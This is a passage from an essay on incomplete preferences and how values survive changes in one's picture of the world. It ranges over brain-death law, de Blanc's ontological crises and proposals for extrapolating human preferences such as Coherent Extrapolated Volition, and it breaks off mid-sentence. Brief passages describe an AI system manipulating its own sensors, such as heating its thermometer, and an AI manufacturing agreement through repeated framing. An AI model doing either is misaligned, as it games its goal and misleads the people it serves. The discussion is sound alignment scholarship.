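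A coin toss between the upload and the life without memories has expected utilities of 500 and 100. Both are above 80, so the person must prefer the coin toss to the plain ordinary life. Yet they don't prefer either of its possible results to the plain ordinary life.

This conflicts with Negative Dominance, the principle that people shouldn't prefer one lottery to another unless they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the principle is incompatible with independence for anyone with preference gaps across a rich enough range of options, and recommends giving up independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses similar results to argue against incompleteness itself.

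The coin toss doesn't seem absurd for someone who sees the two functions as two things they care about, since it gives them a good chance of each. It is much less attractive to someone who is torn about what survival is, because whichever view they ended up taking, they would have accepted a 50% chance of dying.

### Measuring gaps in the laboratory

People with a gap in their preferences will pick something if they have to choose one of two options, just as indifferent people will. Researchers have therefore tried giving people other ways to answer.

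Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people were roughly consistent and showed at least one real indifference. This method is a good way to find indifference, provided people don't also pick two items because they can't rank them.

In an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people choosing between headsets could pay a small amount to decide later, and 35% did so at least once. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, so this is some evidence of gaps in people's preferences. But people may also have paid because they hoped to work out a preference they already had.

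A third method is to let people leave the choice to chance. In an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, between 50% and 75% of participants randomized in a way consistent with imprecise preferences. But some people like to randomize, so Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), tried to separate the two explanations using gambles whose odds participants didn't know. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models with complete preferences. A second experiment suggested that some people randomized because they had gaps in their preferences and others because they liked to. *Difficult Decisions* also links signs of incomplete preferences to deliberate randomization.

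The most direct method is to ask people. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had 639 people compare simple gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. People could rank either gamble higher, rank both "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the answers to predict which gamble each person would prefer in a new pair, and sometimes paid them according to that prediction. They ignored "don't know" answers, so people had no reason to guess.

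Although 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seemed to distinguish this from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to say "don't know" about gambles that differed a lot, and "the same" about gambles that were alike. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the odds, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know, so uncertainty about the odds wasn't the main cause.

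The same people also compared the gambles without the last two options. They reversed 14% of the definite preferences they had expressed when they were free not to choose, and 95% of the people reversed at least one. Reversals were most common for gambles that other people said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many people have gaps in their preferences that they aren't aware of, but accept that people may just choose somewhat randomly.

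Someone who says "I don't know how I rank" these gambles could also have a ranking that they haven't worked out. Results from another version of the experiment make this explanation more likely. When some of the payments were hidden or presented as awkward sums, 76% of people said at least once that they didn't know, and many of them were presumably missing a fact or struggling with the arithmetic. The 39% figure is therefore better evidence of how often people notice that they can't answer than of how often they have no ranking.

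Measured rates of indecision also depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti's review includes an experiment in which 87% of people said they were unsure somewhere on a list of prices, and older experiments in which about 10% were undecided. Some people's choices may not fit a set of utilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices that were both incomplete and intransitive. A set of utilities can't produce intransitive preferences, because each function ranks the options transitively.

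### No value at all

People in these experiments knew what $14 was worth to them, even if they couldn't rank two gambles. Sets of utilities similarly require a person to have some evaluation of each outcome, because every function in the set has to give every outcome a number. The person in our example has two definite evaluations of uploading, 1,000 and 0, and can't settle on one. That could describe someone who finds both of Williams's stories about the brain-swapping machine persuasive, but not someone who has never evaluated uploading.

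We could represent this second person by including a utility function for every possible value of uploading, however high or low. They would then be unable to rank the upload against anything, which seems right, but they would also be unable to rank any two gambles with different chances of uploading. Even a one-in-a-million risk of being uploaded would stop them from preferring the better ordinary life to the plain one, because on some functions uploading is worth minus a million. Someone might be that cautious, but only because they thought uploading could be extraordinarily bad, which is already an evaluation of it.

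The two people would also make up their minds differently. The first can discard one of the functions and keep every preference they had before. The second has to come up with a value for uploading, which their existing preferences may not determine. Petersen makes a related distinction between learning which of several foreseen possibilities has occurred and becoming aware of one that nobody had foreseen.

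Both people might say "I don't know" when asked to compare an upload with an ordinary life. An interviewer could learn more by asking what risk of being uploaded they would accept for a slightly better ordinary life. The first person should give roughly the same answer each time, which is 1 in 81 if they accept only gambles they definitely prefer. The second might also name a figure, but it would probably depend on whatever number the interviewer mentioned first.

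## When the concepts behind a value break down

Someone may be unable to say how much they would value being uploaded because they value things like staying alive, and it is unclear whether being uploaded counts as staying alive. Designers of AI systems can face a similar problem if they define a goal in terms of one model of the world and the system later adopts a better one. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and the agent is in crisis if its goals refer to things that its improved model no longer contains.

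De Blanc's example is a system that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model equates temperature with the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. The system's utility function assigns a number to every state of the old model but to none of the states of the new one, so the system can't evaluate its plans.

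One possible solution is to define the goal by the signals the system receives, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers want the system to change the world, and it might manipulate the signals instead. For example, a system that had to keep a room warm could heat its own thermometer.

### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then values it by its translation. If *U* is the old utility function and φ is the translation, the new utility function is *U* ∘ φ, which means applying φ first and then *U*. A new state can translate into a mixture of old ones, with a probability for each. The method has four steps:

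1. Write down, for both models, how each action changes the state and what the agent would observe in each state.
2. Choose a translation φ from new states to old ones, and another, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones.
3. Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction, compare the observations too, and then do the same in the other direction.
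4. Adjust both translations until the total mismatch is as small as possible.

In symbols, if *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the old and new models' predictions about an action, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ their predictions about observations, the aim is to make

φ⁻¹*T*₀φ ≈ *T*₁ and *A*₀φ ≈ *A*₁,

along with the matching conditions for the other direction.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program found several different translations, depending on where the search started, and he kept the best from ten runs:

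| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

But in the old corridor, the right end was also three steps from the left end, while in the new one these are different places. De Blanc mentions "three steps from the left end" as a slightly less plausible reading of the goal. His method matches places by what the agent would see there and what its actions would do, so it rejects this reading. That rule is sensible, but the old goal didn't require it.

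The gap is more obvious if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The method would then make the middle of the new corridor worth about half as much as the second place, but the old goal doesn't determine whether the middle is half as good, just as good or worthless. Or suppose an agent wants to get as far right as it can along a line of ten positions, then discovers that there are a hundred. If every ten new positions translate into one old position, the agent won't care which of the last ten it reaches. We could make the value rise smoothly instead, but only by adding a preference for smoothness that the agent never had.

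De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Selfishness and pain in a world of particles

The cryptographer Wei Dai thinks people already face an ontological crisis. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains only everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer applies to anything in its model.

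People's everyday picture of the world contains themselves, other people and mindless matter. To be selfish, a person only has to treat one item in this picture, themselves, differently from the rest. Physics has no such item, so an agent that thought only in terms of particles would need a detailed description of which ones made up itself. Pain raises the same difficulty. In the everyday picture, it is a property attached to a person. Physics has no such property, and nobody knows exactly which patterns of particles amount to pain.

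Dai suggests that people cope by keeping their old picture of the world for valuing things and adding new knowledge piecemeal. A dentist can learn how an anaesthetic blocks nerve signals, and use it to prevent pain, without deciding what pain is. Dai admires this solution but doubts it could handle a future with minds running on strange hardware, huge numbers of copied minds, or groups of minds that merge without clear boundaries. For example, someone who believes everybody's vote should count equally doesn't need a theory of what counts as one person now, but she would if a candidate could make a million copies of himself before the election.

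He doesn't regard losing faith in God as a severe crisis, because the rest of the believer's picture of the world survives. He also thinks there may be no principled way to translate people's values into a more accurate picture.

A sceptic could point out that nobody has trouble eating an apple after learning that it consists of atoms. But people do disagree about when a foetus can feel pain and which animals can. It isn't clear whether they lack a fact or whether their concept of pain doesn't determine an answer.

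Another reply is that people's values already apply to the physical world, because a person's brain turns the world of particles into an everyday picture and then turns that picture into a judgment. This works as long as the first step gives a steady result. But if a man's uploaded sister speaks to him from a screen, he might see a person when she jokes about their childhood and a program when the video freezes.

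A third reply is that ontological crises don't change people's deepest values. On this view, people ultimately want to feel, for example, safe, loved and competent. Their brains compute these feelings from cues, beginning with ones like a parent's smile, regardless of what they believe about physics. This may explain why most changes of belief have so little effect on what people want. But if people wanted only feelings, far more of them should have accepted Nozick's experience machine. Someone who wants to be loved, and not just to feel loved, would still have to decide whether a copy of their wife could love them.

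### Rescuing a value

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the reference website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a default for such cases. If something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should go on valuing it under its new description. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends that they accept that heat was always moving particles and go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. He would treat happiness and moral responsibility the same way.

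He concedes that a wish to be consistent doesn't favour this response, since a person who stops caring about warmth is as consistent as one who cares about moving particles. He appeals instead to people who haven't made up their minds, and who will probably think it silly to end up valuing nothing. They can ask what they would have valued if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them it was alarming.

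This seems a good answer to despair, but it helps less when one concept covers several things. Yudkowsky says that people who had valued the heat of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire might need a more complicated rescue. Staying alive may be more like this mixed case than like warmth alone, because uploading would separate things that have always gone together. Asking what people would think if they had grown up knowing the truth may not help either. Someone who grew up among uploads would probably think of uploading as survival, while someone who grew up where it was illegal might think of it as suicide, even if both knew exactly how it worked.

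### The Harvard committee

Medicine has already separated heart failure and brain failure, which used to occur together. For most of history, people whose hearts stopped lost all brain function within minutes, and people whose brains stopped working soon stopped breathing. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep people breathing after their brains had stopped working. By the 1960s, hospitals had patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains would never work again, and someone had to decide whether these patients were alive.

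These patients resemble the middle of de Blanc's corridor. They had a pulse, like living people, but were as unresponsive as the dead. Calling a patient half dead would not have helped a surgeon decide whether to remove the heart for transplant.

A committee at Harvard Medical School, led by Henry Beecher, proposed an answer in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams and colleagues, 1968), which set out to define irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death". The patient must show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes, and no unaided movement or breathing, including during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the diagnosis. The committee said doctors should repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs.

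The committee gave two reasons for needing a definition. Irreversible coma was a burden on patients, their families and hospitals, and obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Neither reason is evidence that the new definition was what people had always meant by "dead".

The committee's own summary of the law suggests that they hadn't. In a 1958 case, a car crash in Arkansas had killed a man and left his wife in a coma for 17 days. Someone argued in court that the couple had died at the same moment, since neither had regained consciousness. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the argument, reasoning that an unconscious person who is still breathing is not dead. Beecher and his colleagues therefore advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise they would be turning it off on someone the law still considered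 alive.

The committee also argued that the heartbeat had been a good enough criterion because the brain died soon after the heart stopped. If so, perhaps people had only ever cared about the heart as a sign of something else, which could have been the patient's consciousness or the life of the body as a whole. The ethicist Robert Truog told The Harvard Gazette (2018) that the committee was confident it could identify patients who would never wake up, but that calling them dead is not entirely intuitive. The ventilator did not force anyone to adopt a particular definition. *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, a study of the committee's files, reports that researchers disputed and negotiated many features of brain death throughout the 1960s.

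### A uniform law

Several American states soon allowed doctors to declare death by testing the brain, but others didn't, so the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in the next. The President's Commission's *Defining Death* (1981) recommended a single law for all states, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped.

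The commission called this a restatement of traditional standards and tried to change the law as little as possible. It refused to count people as dead if they had lost only their cognitive functions and could still breathe unaided, because doing so "would radically change the meaning of death". It considered several accounts of what death is, including the end of the body's integrated functioning, the loss of personal identity and the departure of the soul. It did not choose between them, but found its proposal consistent with every account except perhaps the one that equates life with the flow of air and blood. *Defining Death Anew*, a history by Anne Clinton, concludes that the drafters avoided the philosophical questions to gain support, which left the definition ambiguous.

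### The failed revision

The act originally rested on the claim that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so that biological death quickly follows brain death. This turned out to be wrong. *The Enigma of Brain Death* explains that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, adds that about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control urine concentration. Doctors who follow the accepted tests therefore declare some people dead even though they haven't lost "all functions of the entire brain".

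The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, tried to fix this. One draft would have brought the law closer to the tests by requiring only permanent coma, the loss of unaided breathing and the loss of brainstem reflexes. A Catholic bioethics centre and the US Catholic bishops jointly objected that this would replace a standard of whole-brain death with one of partial brain death (NCBC and USCCB 2023). BioEdge (2025) reports that 107 experts rejected a different proposal, though they agreed that the act needed revision. They included John Finnis and Peter Singer, philosophers who disagree about most questions of life and death.

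A survey covered by Medical Xpress (2023) likewise found that medical organizations and patient advocacy groups supported a revision but were deeply divided over what it should contain. The drafting committee stopped work in 2023. In *By Statute or by Common Law?*, committee leaders Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024) call this a pause to allow more democratic deliberation.

The arguments have continued. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026) describes parents who sued to stop a hospital from testing whether their two-year-old daughter was brain dead. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) reports bioethicists' doubts about a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them. The dead donor rule requires donors to be dead before surgeons remove their vital organs.

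### Did the new standard report what people valued?

Suppose a patient's relatives cared only about whether she would ever wake up. They could decide to stop treatment without deciding whether she was dead. But they would have the same reason to stop treating a patient who would never wake but could breathe unaided, and the act counts that patient as alive. If they instead cared about the life of her body, the brain standard suited them only as long as brain death quickly ended that life, so the later evidence gave them a reason to abandon the standard.

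The standard therefore doesn't follow neatly from either value. People with different values seem to have been able to accept it, partly because they didn't have to agree on why. In that sense, it settled a question that their existing values had left open or answered in conflicting ways.

The survival of the brain standard for death is weak evidence that people had wanted it all along. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Controversies in the Determination of Death* notes that most transplant organs in the United States came from donors whom doctors had declared dead by that standard. More patients would have died if it had been abandoned, so people had a reason to keep it whatever they thought of the original argument.

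Many people's preferences about donation may not depend on how death is defined. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2015 survey of 1,096 Americans about an irreversibly comatose patient. The scenario stated that donating organs would cause the patient's death, yet 71% thought such a donation should be legal. For these people, redefining death made transplants lawful without changing which outcome they preferred. For someone who thinks that doctors must never kill, whether the donation is acceptable depends on whether the patient is already dead, so a new definition might change what they prefer. We don't know how often this happened, because finding out would take surveys of the same people before and after they heard of brain death.

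### Three kinds of mother

Surrogacy separated the roles of a mother, as ventilators separated the signs of death, but people could more easily do without a single answer to who the mother is. A doctor who asks about a family history of breast cancer needs to know about the genetic mother. A midwife needs to know about the woman who is pregnant, and a school about the woman who is bringing up the child. Once people have a separate word for each role, most of these questions have obvious answers. But if two women both want to raise the child, a court has to choose between them, and having separate words doesn't settle which one it should choose.

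Death is harder to divide up, because burial, inheritance, widowhood and organ donation have traditionally all depended on one event. Still, it might be possible to count someone as dead for organ donation but not yet for inheritance. In a Canadian survey that the scoping review also covers, 58% of respondents agreed that organ donation should use different definitions of death.

### Narrow changes and wide ones

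These cases suggest that people can live with a broken concept for a long time. Doctors have diagnosed brain death for over fifty years without agreement about why it counts as death. People argued about it case by case and kept using the old concept of death everywhere else, much as Dai describes.

They could do this because the change was narrow. Thumma and colleagues estimate that brain death accounts for less than 0.5% of deaths in the United States, and about 2% of those in hospitals. The traditional signs of death still work for nearly everyone else. Surrogacy also left most families as they were. Neither change gave people reason to rethink what a person is or how to count people.

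Uploading could affect every death in a society and disrupt many concepts at once. If a man's body dies and his upload survives, his wife might not know whether she is a widow, and his children might not know whether they can inherit his house. A judge couldn't settle these questions by asking whether he is still the same person, because that concept would have broken down too. Surrogacy was easier for judges because they could rely on settled ideas about what a child needs.

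Unlike a brain-dead patient, who can't object to a doctor's verdict, an upload could also hire a lawyer and argue that it was alive. Before a court could decide how much weight to give that testimony, it would need a view on whether the upload was a person, and whether it was the person who had signed the will.

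## Extrapolating preferences to worlds no one has considered

People who don't know what they think of an uploaded society could try to work out what they would think if they understood it better. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed ways to do this on people's behalf, called extrapolation. AI researchers are interested because a powerful system might have to act in situations that nobody had considered when its designers built it. The proposals differ mainly in how far they depart from the person's current self.

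### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

This is easy to work out because Fred already wants the diamond. Working out what an advanced AI should do is much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how that education went. Some of his present wishes still apply, though. He wouldn't want a machine to cover the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

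Yudkowsky proposes that the first very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want. It would predict how people's decisions would change if they:

1. knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
2. thought for longer or more intelligently, like someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and would see a simpler way after another week;
3. were more like the people they wish they were;
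4. had grown up further together, since people don't form their views alone.

The third change can reverse a decision. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

The AI would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

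Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not making people fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop instead of guessing. Yudkowsky had doubts about the rules for agreement before he published them, because they might make it too hard to correct the designers' early mistakes.

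The proposal therefore doesn't assume that everyone has a defined preference about everything. But the AI would have to notice when a preference was missing, and it might not be able to tell from the spread. Suppose the AI always used the same cheerful argument to introduce uploading to its model of Fred. The model might approve every time, and the AI would report very little spread in a preference that the argument had created. Bidders in the noise auctions likewise came to agree on arbitrary prices.

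### One question at a time

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a much smaller step. He treats a preference as a judgment that one thing would be better than another within a person's mental picture of a situation. People make few such judgments at any moment. Someone choosing lunch isn't thinking about music, but could say at once which of two songs they prefer. Armstrong would therefore count the judgments a person would make if something brief, such as an email or a friend's question, brought a situation to mind.

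He calls a question a one-step hypothetical if it raises a problem the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The AI would predict the person's first reaction, without imagining them as smarter or as having gone through years of argument. It would consider only the first such question in a short period, perhaps a week, so that it couldn't lead the person to a particular answer through a series of questions.

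A reader asked Armstrong whether this would reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, and he replied that it would do a bit of both. He expects answers to new questions to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar ones, depending on the wording and timing. But he doesn't expect the answers to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

The AI would predict most of these answers rather than ask for them, so people wouldn't go on to defend something they happened to say. That removes one way a question can create a lasting preference, but wording would still have an effect. If someone would welcome a world under one description and reject it under another, predicting both reactions perfectly wouldn't determine which one the AI should act on.

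Armstrong's wider agenda is to combine such judgments into a single utility function. The simplest method is to give each judgment a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it, and add them up:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*).

Here *u*₁ is the value that the first judgment gives to a world *x*, and *w*₁ is its weight. Armstrong thinks addition may not suit preferences about what kind of person to be. If someone wants to be both honest and brave, adding the two would let enough bravery make up for constant lying. He suggests combining such preferences with a "smooth minimum", so that the total depends mostly on the one the person satisfies least.

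People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. A woman who enjoys her colleague's failures may wish that she didn't, and the AI would give less weight to her enjoyment. Meta-preferences can help with new cases too. Someone with no view about uploads might want to treat all suffering beings equally, and so give an upload's pain the same weight as a dog's or a child's. Strong meta-preferences could even change the method of combining judgments.

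Armstrong accepts that parts of the method are somewhat arbitrary, including how strong a meta-preference must be to change the method. He wants an adequate result and doubts that a best one exists. This seems a sensible aim for a machine that has to act. But the method gives every world a number, even if the person had no ranking. If someone's judgments in favour of uploading have a total weight of 3 and those against have 2, the sum favours uploading, although the person may still be undecided. A set of utility functions would leave such options unranked. Armstrong prefers a single function partly because he thinks events tend to push agents into acquiring one. The rules that Petersen and others have proposed for avoiding money pumps cast some doubt on that claim.

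Wei Dai objects that many people have terrible meta-preferences. For example, a man might be ignorant about uploading and want never to change his mind about it. In such cases, Armstrong would give ordinary preferences more weight than meta-preferences. That would often be wise, but it means the designer's opinion of a meta-preference helps determine what the person supposedly wants.

### Advisers with perfect knowledge

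Philosophers were extrapolating preferences long before anyone proposed having computers do it. Bernard Williams gave the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of petrol because they think it is gin. It seems wrong to say they have a reason to drink it. Henry Sidgwick considered in 1874 whether a person's good is what they would desire if they foresaw all the consequences of their actions.

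Later philosophers switched from what a person's fully informed self would want to what that self would advise. The pseudonymous blogger crazy88 and a co-author explain why in an article. Someone going to the cinema has a reason to look up when the film starts. Their fully informed self already knows, so it has no wish to look it up, but it can still advise them to do so.

Norlin (1995) reviews two objections that Connie Rosati raised to such theories in 1995. One is that a person may not care what the adviser wants for them. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts people when a friend points out their faults. A person without empathy may not care about the adviser's recommendations, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

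She also objects that a single adviser may be unable to compare very different lives. Perhaps only a sympathetic person can fully appreciate a life of caring for others, and only an insensitive one can appreciate a life of ignoring them. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible, and that her arguments don't apply to an adviser who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. That more limited adviser could handle the petrol case, but might not know enough to compare ordinary life with life as an upload.

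David Sobel had made four related objections in 1994, which crazy88 and the co-author apply to coherent extrapolated volition:

- A person's outlook changes, so their ideal selves at 20 and at 60 may give conflicting advice.
- To compare lives without bias, an adviser might have to live one, forget it, live the next, and finally remember them all. Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it.
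- Going through all this might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

The last objection seems especially relevant to uploading. After a thousand years as a brilliant upload, a woman's ideal self might see her present life the way we would see life with severe brain damage. But that wouldn't show that her present life is bad for her.

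crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of the person who had developed in different ways, and let them vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life, so they think this avoids the first three objections, though not the fourth. They concede that it matters who sits in the parliament. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random would produce a government of the mad.

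They also argue that an AI doesn't need a perfect definition of what is good for someone, only a good enough estimate. This is a fair defence as long as there is something to estimate. The philosopher David Enoch uses the example of a watch, whose battery we have reason to keep charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right. Similarly, making someone calmer and better informed could help them discover a preference they already have. If they have none, there is nothing to discover, but a parliament of their possible selves would still produce an answer by voting.

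### The novel that makes people selfish

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. Before reading it, the altruist would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards would call it an insight. Telling an AI to give the person "full information" doesn't settle which description is right, or whether the altruist's extrapolated self should read the novel.

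Even if the extrapolated self eventually reads everything, the order in which it reads may affect what it concludes. In an online discussion of Oleg Trott's post *Alignment*, a commenter lists several such objections. Someone called Marcello argues that a person's mood when they first hear an argument could affect which arguments they come to trust. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that there is no standard way to make a person more intelligent. A designer could improve a woman's memory, her reasoning or her understanding of other people's feelings, and each improvement might lead her to a different view of uploading.

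An engineer can't leave these choices vague. In a comment on crazy88's article, Yudkowsky points out that telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless until somebody defines a good move in terms the program can check. Chess at least has rules that define winning, but a designer has no similar standard for extrapolating someone's preferences correctly.

Carlsmith thinks that people asked to choose the method themselves may be as torn about methods as they are about everything else. Asking their ideal self to choose doesn't help, because we would first have to decide how to idealize them. The resulting self's approval of the method isn't enough either, since successful brainwashing could make its victims grateful for it.

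Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and insists that filling it with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It can't explain why in terms he would understand. Carlsmith doubts there is a fact about whether this self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

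More information could even increase the number of options that a person can't rank. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) notes that idealizing people rules out mistakes such as drinking petrol but also adds desires they had never considered, as someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it. Horne imagines a woman who wants health, friendship, a meaningful life and, above all, to protect the environment. Her current values might develop into those of a marine biologist in one ideal self and a violent eco-terrorist in another. The terrorist would despise the biologist's comfortable life, and the biologist would be horrified by the terrorist.

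### If the extrapolations disagree

These objections show that the result of extrapolation could depend on the method, not that it always would. Suppose all of a man's extrapolated selves rejected the uploaded society, whatever order they learned about it in and however a designer had improved their minds. That would be good evidence that his present values already counted against it. It wouldn't be conclusive because, as Carlsmith points out, every version might have accepted some irresistible but mistaken idea. Everyone who tries an addictive drug might come to want it, but this doesn't show that they wanted it all along.

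It may be easier to agree on what to avoid. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, however much they disagreed about mirrors and puppies. In the discussion of *Alignment*, one commenter accepts that people's values depend on their experiences but thinks humanity would love a great many possible futures, so picking one of them at random would be a very good outcome. Yudkowsky similarly accepts that different definitions of volition might lead to different results, and isn't troubled by this as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. This is a good reason to worry less about the outcome, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the future they get to the other possible ones.

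Another commenter on *Alignment* suggests extrapolating only a little way. Someone twice as clever, with ten times as much time and information, might reach much the same view by most routes, even if extrapolating further would not lead to a single view. The commenter compares this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many separate hollows. This is only a guess about how people's values would change, though it fits Yudkowsky's advice to be more cautious about distant extrapolations.

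An AI could also report the disagreement instead of resolving it. Suppose 60% of a woman's extrapolated selves would accept uploading and 40% would refuse. That wouldn't mean there is a 60% chance that she prefers uploading. She may have no preference about it, and the figure might have been 30% if the designer had simulated a different range of lives. The report would still be useful, because it would give the AI a reason not to decide for her. Yudkowsky recommends leaving options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet.

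Carlsmith thinks people should then decide for themselves which of their possible selves to listen to. He sees this choice as partly an act of self-creation, and says a person could reject their ideal self even if every method produced the same one. Horne likewise argues that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self has authority, so deciding what to do is partly "deciding who to be". This resembles Chang's idea that people can commit themselves to one of two options that are on a par.

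Choosing which selves to be guided by seems a reasonable way for someone to decide whether to be uploaded. A woman who chooses her more adventurous selves has constructed a preference, but she has done so deliberately and can explain why. This is less satisfactory for choosing between whole societies, because her neighbour may choose more cautious selves, and they can't both get the society they want.

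### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about an answer might still agree on how to reach one. Researchers tested this in a survey of about 1,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. About 20% of respondents strongly agreed that abortion early in pregnancy was immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who didn't think it immoral said that strong scientific evidence that the foetus was conscious wouldn't change their minds. If they are right about themselves, giving people more facts might change their moral views less than supporters of extrapolation expect.

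The researchers then asked whether a good social policy is one that:

- a democratic government creates;
- a team of world-class experts creates;
- maximizes happiness;
- most people consent to;
- the respondent's friends and family agree with;
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time;
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree.

Respondents judged these mechanisms in general and then in an imaginary future society whose members are well-meaning, highly educated and cleverer than anyone alive today. They also judged the mechanisms assuming this society had reached the opposite of their own view, first in general and then on abortion. Support fell when the society disagreed with them, and fell further when the disagreement was about abortion. Even then, average support stayed positive for every mechanism except agreement among friends and family.

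The researchers call this mild evidence that people would accept the results of reflection. The great majority of respondents expected the mechanisms to produce results a bit more like their own views, and those who expected this most strongly tended to be more supportive. The correlations were below 0.5, so this probably doesn't explain all the support. But respondents who found it hard to believe that such wise people would disagree with them may not have taken the later questions seriously. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, these respondents were not representative of the American public, and none of the questions mentioned AI.

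Accepting a policy is also different from coming to prefer it. Someone who loses a referendum can accept the result and still think the other side was wrong. The survey therefore gives some support to letting a process of reflection settle what society does, but it doesn't show that the process would reveal what the respondents want. Many respondents also had firm views on the question in the survey. People with no view of an uploaded society might be happier to leave the decision to others, or might be more nervous because they couldn't tell whether the process had gone wrong.

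### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some researchers think that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences in the first place. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize the common assumption that people's choices are slightly unreliable attempts to maximize a utility function. In the most popular version, the probability *P* that a person makes a choice *c* is

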